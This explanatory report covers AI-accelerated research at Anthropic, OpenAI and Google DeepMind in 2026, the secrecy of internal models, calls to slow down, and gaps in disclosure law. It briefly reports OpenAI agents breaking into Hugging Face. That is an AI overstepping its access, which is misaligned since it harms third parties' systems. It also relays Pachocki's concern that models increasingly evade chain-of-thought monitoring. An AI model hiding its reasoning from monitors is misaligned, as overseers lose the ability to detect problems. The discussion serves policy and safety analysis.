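Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data between August and October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

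Anthropic's composite score from many tests rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), but estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

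In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The company's overall pace of progress can increase much less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment much faster with AI still has to wait for the training run. Even doubling that pace is a large gain, because the company then makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

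Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise an ordinary rate of progress. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI that helps to build better AI.) The lasting acceleration becomes visible only when the unreleased models are included. Withholding therefore hid both the size of the gap between public and unreleased models and how fast it was growing, and a government that planned from public models would have expected too little progress.

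Anthropic's public statements also made the research speedup from AI seem slightly smaller than its private ones did. Brinsa reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was just under 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

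The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock-market launch filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

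Mowshowitz thinks this puts the real world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose, because the scenario's figures describe how fast a company finds better training methods, while METR mostly measured how fast test scores rise. The scenario also depends on AI soon being able to do all AI research, and on progress then continuing to accelerate by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second, because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments.

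Outsiders can't check much of this. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

### OpenAI's agents, and Google's two answers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor. This figure measures how long the agents ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as three days of research output, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. People still did almost all the high-level planning, and they had to step in on more than half of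 the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

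The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but they succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose a project needs five consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and success on one doesn't affect the next. An agent would finish all five without help about 2% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% in March. Agents therefore still need a person available to help, but they have improved a great deal in seven months.

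Spending suggests that researchers find them useful anyway. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report, gives a figure of $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

Google DeepMind gave a different answer in October. Decrypt reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

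But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The effect may have become noticeable within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for the ordinary help that programmers get from AI. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it came with figures and the November one didn't. At the least, AI doesn't seem to have sped up research equally at every company.

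The scenario's other assumption, that the public is left with old models, fits 2026 less well. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, only a few weeks after restricting the model's use in its own research for security reasons. Anthropic released a new public model in November. Neither company has yet withheld its best general model for as long as OpenBrain does.

### Whether research models will stay inside

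That could change as models get better at research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, half expected secrecy, 20% expected public release, and the rest gave answers in between, such as that it would depend on the company. Asked a broader question, 17 of the 25 said that advanced coding and research abilities would increasingly go to companies or governments and stay out of public view.

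The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which 12 participants mentioned. Ten pointed to a shortage of computing power, because chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, the chips would be better used for research than for selling access to the model, even if rivals learned nothing from that access.

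Ten participants also thought that money would push companies toward release. A startup founder said that labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, and investors want revenue to grow. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public add to this pressure. But a company can satisfy investors with a model weaker than its best, as long as it is better than what competitors sell.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had written or thought about self-improving AI, so the group may take the idea more seriously than most researchers. The participants also spoke before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview or OpenAI described Astra as its biggest competitive advantage. Both events make internal use look more attractive than it did then.

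### Slowing development as well

Lifland would accept delays in public release if companies also slowed development and internal use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for slowing down in his September 6 essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

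Pachocki's concern applies directly to models that work inside a company. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and he says this is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at controlling what they write, and they can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. A company that hands its research to such a model would find it harder to notice if something went wrong.

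Pachocki considers defense against other people's AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness." Kahn finds this argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. His criticism is only partly fair, because Pachocki limits the argument himself. Pachocki also says there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models available. That supports giving today's models to defenders much more than it supports hurrying the next one.

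OpenAI is still working toward automated AI research. Pachocki says he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier, but that this doesn't make it the right choice for the field as a whole. Anthropic is in the same position. On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI, while METR was finding that his own company had roughly doubled its pace. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without delaying powerful AI. For this reason, about 1,300 employees of the major Western labs have asked the US government to help with pacing.

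OpenAI's experience last summer shows that when a company restricts work on some models, the work can shift to others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7 it restricted research with Astra, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting capacity to other models. Work on weaker models may add less to the frontier, so the restriction probably still slowed progress there. But a rule that covers one model lets the company use its chips for others, including models it hasn't disclosed.

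### What the law makes companies disclose

Governments could also require companies to report on their internal models, which would tell the public more about them without giving rivals or criminals access to the models themselves. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found gaps in all of them.

| Rules | How they treat internal models | An important gap |
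|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use | Exempt systems made and used only for scientific research, and require detailed model reports only once a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | Uses terms such as "extensively" to decide what counts, without defining them |
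| New York's RAISE Act | Requires similar summaries, and developers have to register | Registration identifies the developers but not their internal models |
| A proposed US federal law | Would let regulators demand code, data and model weights | Could be enforced only when a company releases a system externally |

The European research exemption matters most for a case like OpenBrain's. A company could argue that a model which designs experiments and writes training code is used only for scientific research, even though it also shapes the company's next products, which millions of people will use. A court might disagree, but probably not until long after the work was done.

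Reports also go out of date. California and New York require summaries every three months, and in that period the length of task a model can handle grows by about 80%, at the doubling time METR currently reports. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can adjust an internal model continuously, without a launch. In Europe, the developer decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

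Other industries face closer supervision than AI developers. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their plans before starting a trial. AI regulators mostly learn what the developer chooses to tell them. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no such protection. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 from a whistleblower.

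OpenAI supports a legal duty for itself and its competitors to publish their progress toward self-improving AI. Releasing a model doesn't give the public this information. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have, so a legislator could try the same model for a week and still not know how much it was speeding up its maker's research.

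Companies worry that disclosure would help rivals go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave this as a reason for the redactions in METR's assessment, but accepted that they made the assessment harder to check. The worry is reasonable for training methods but much less so for dates. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful facts METR had was the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A company could publish that date for every internal model, along with a few test scores, and competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build the models.
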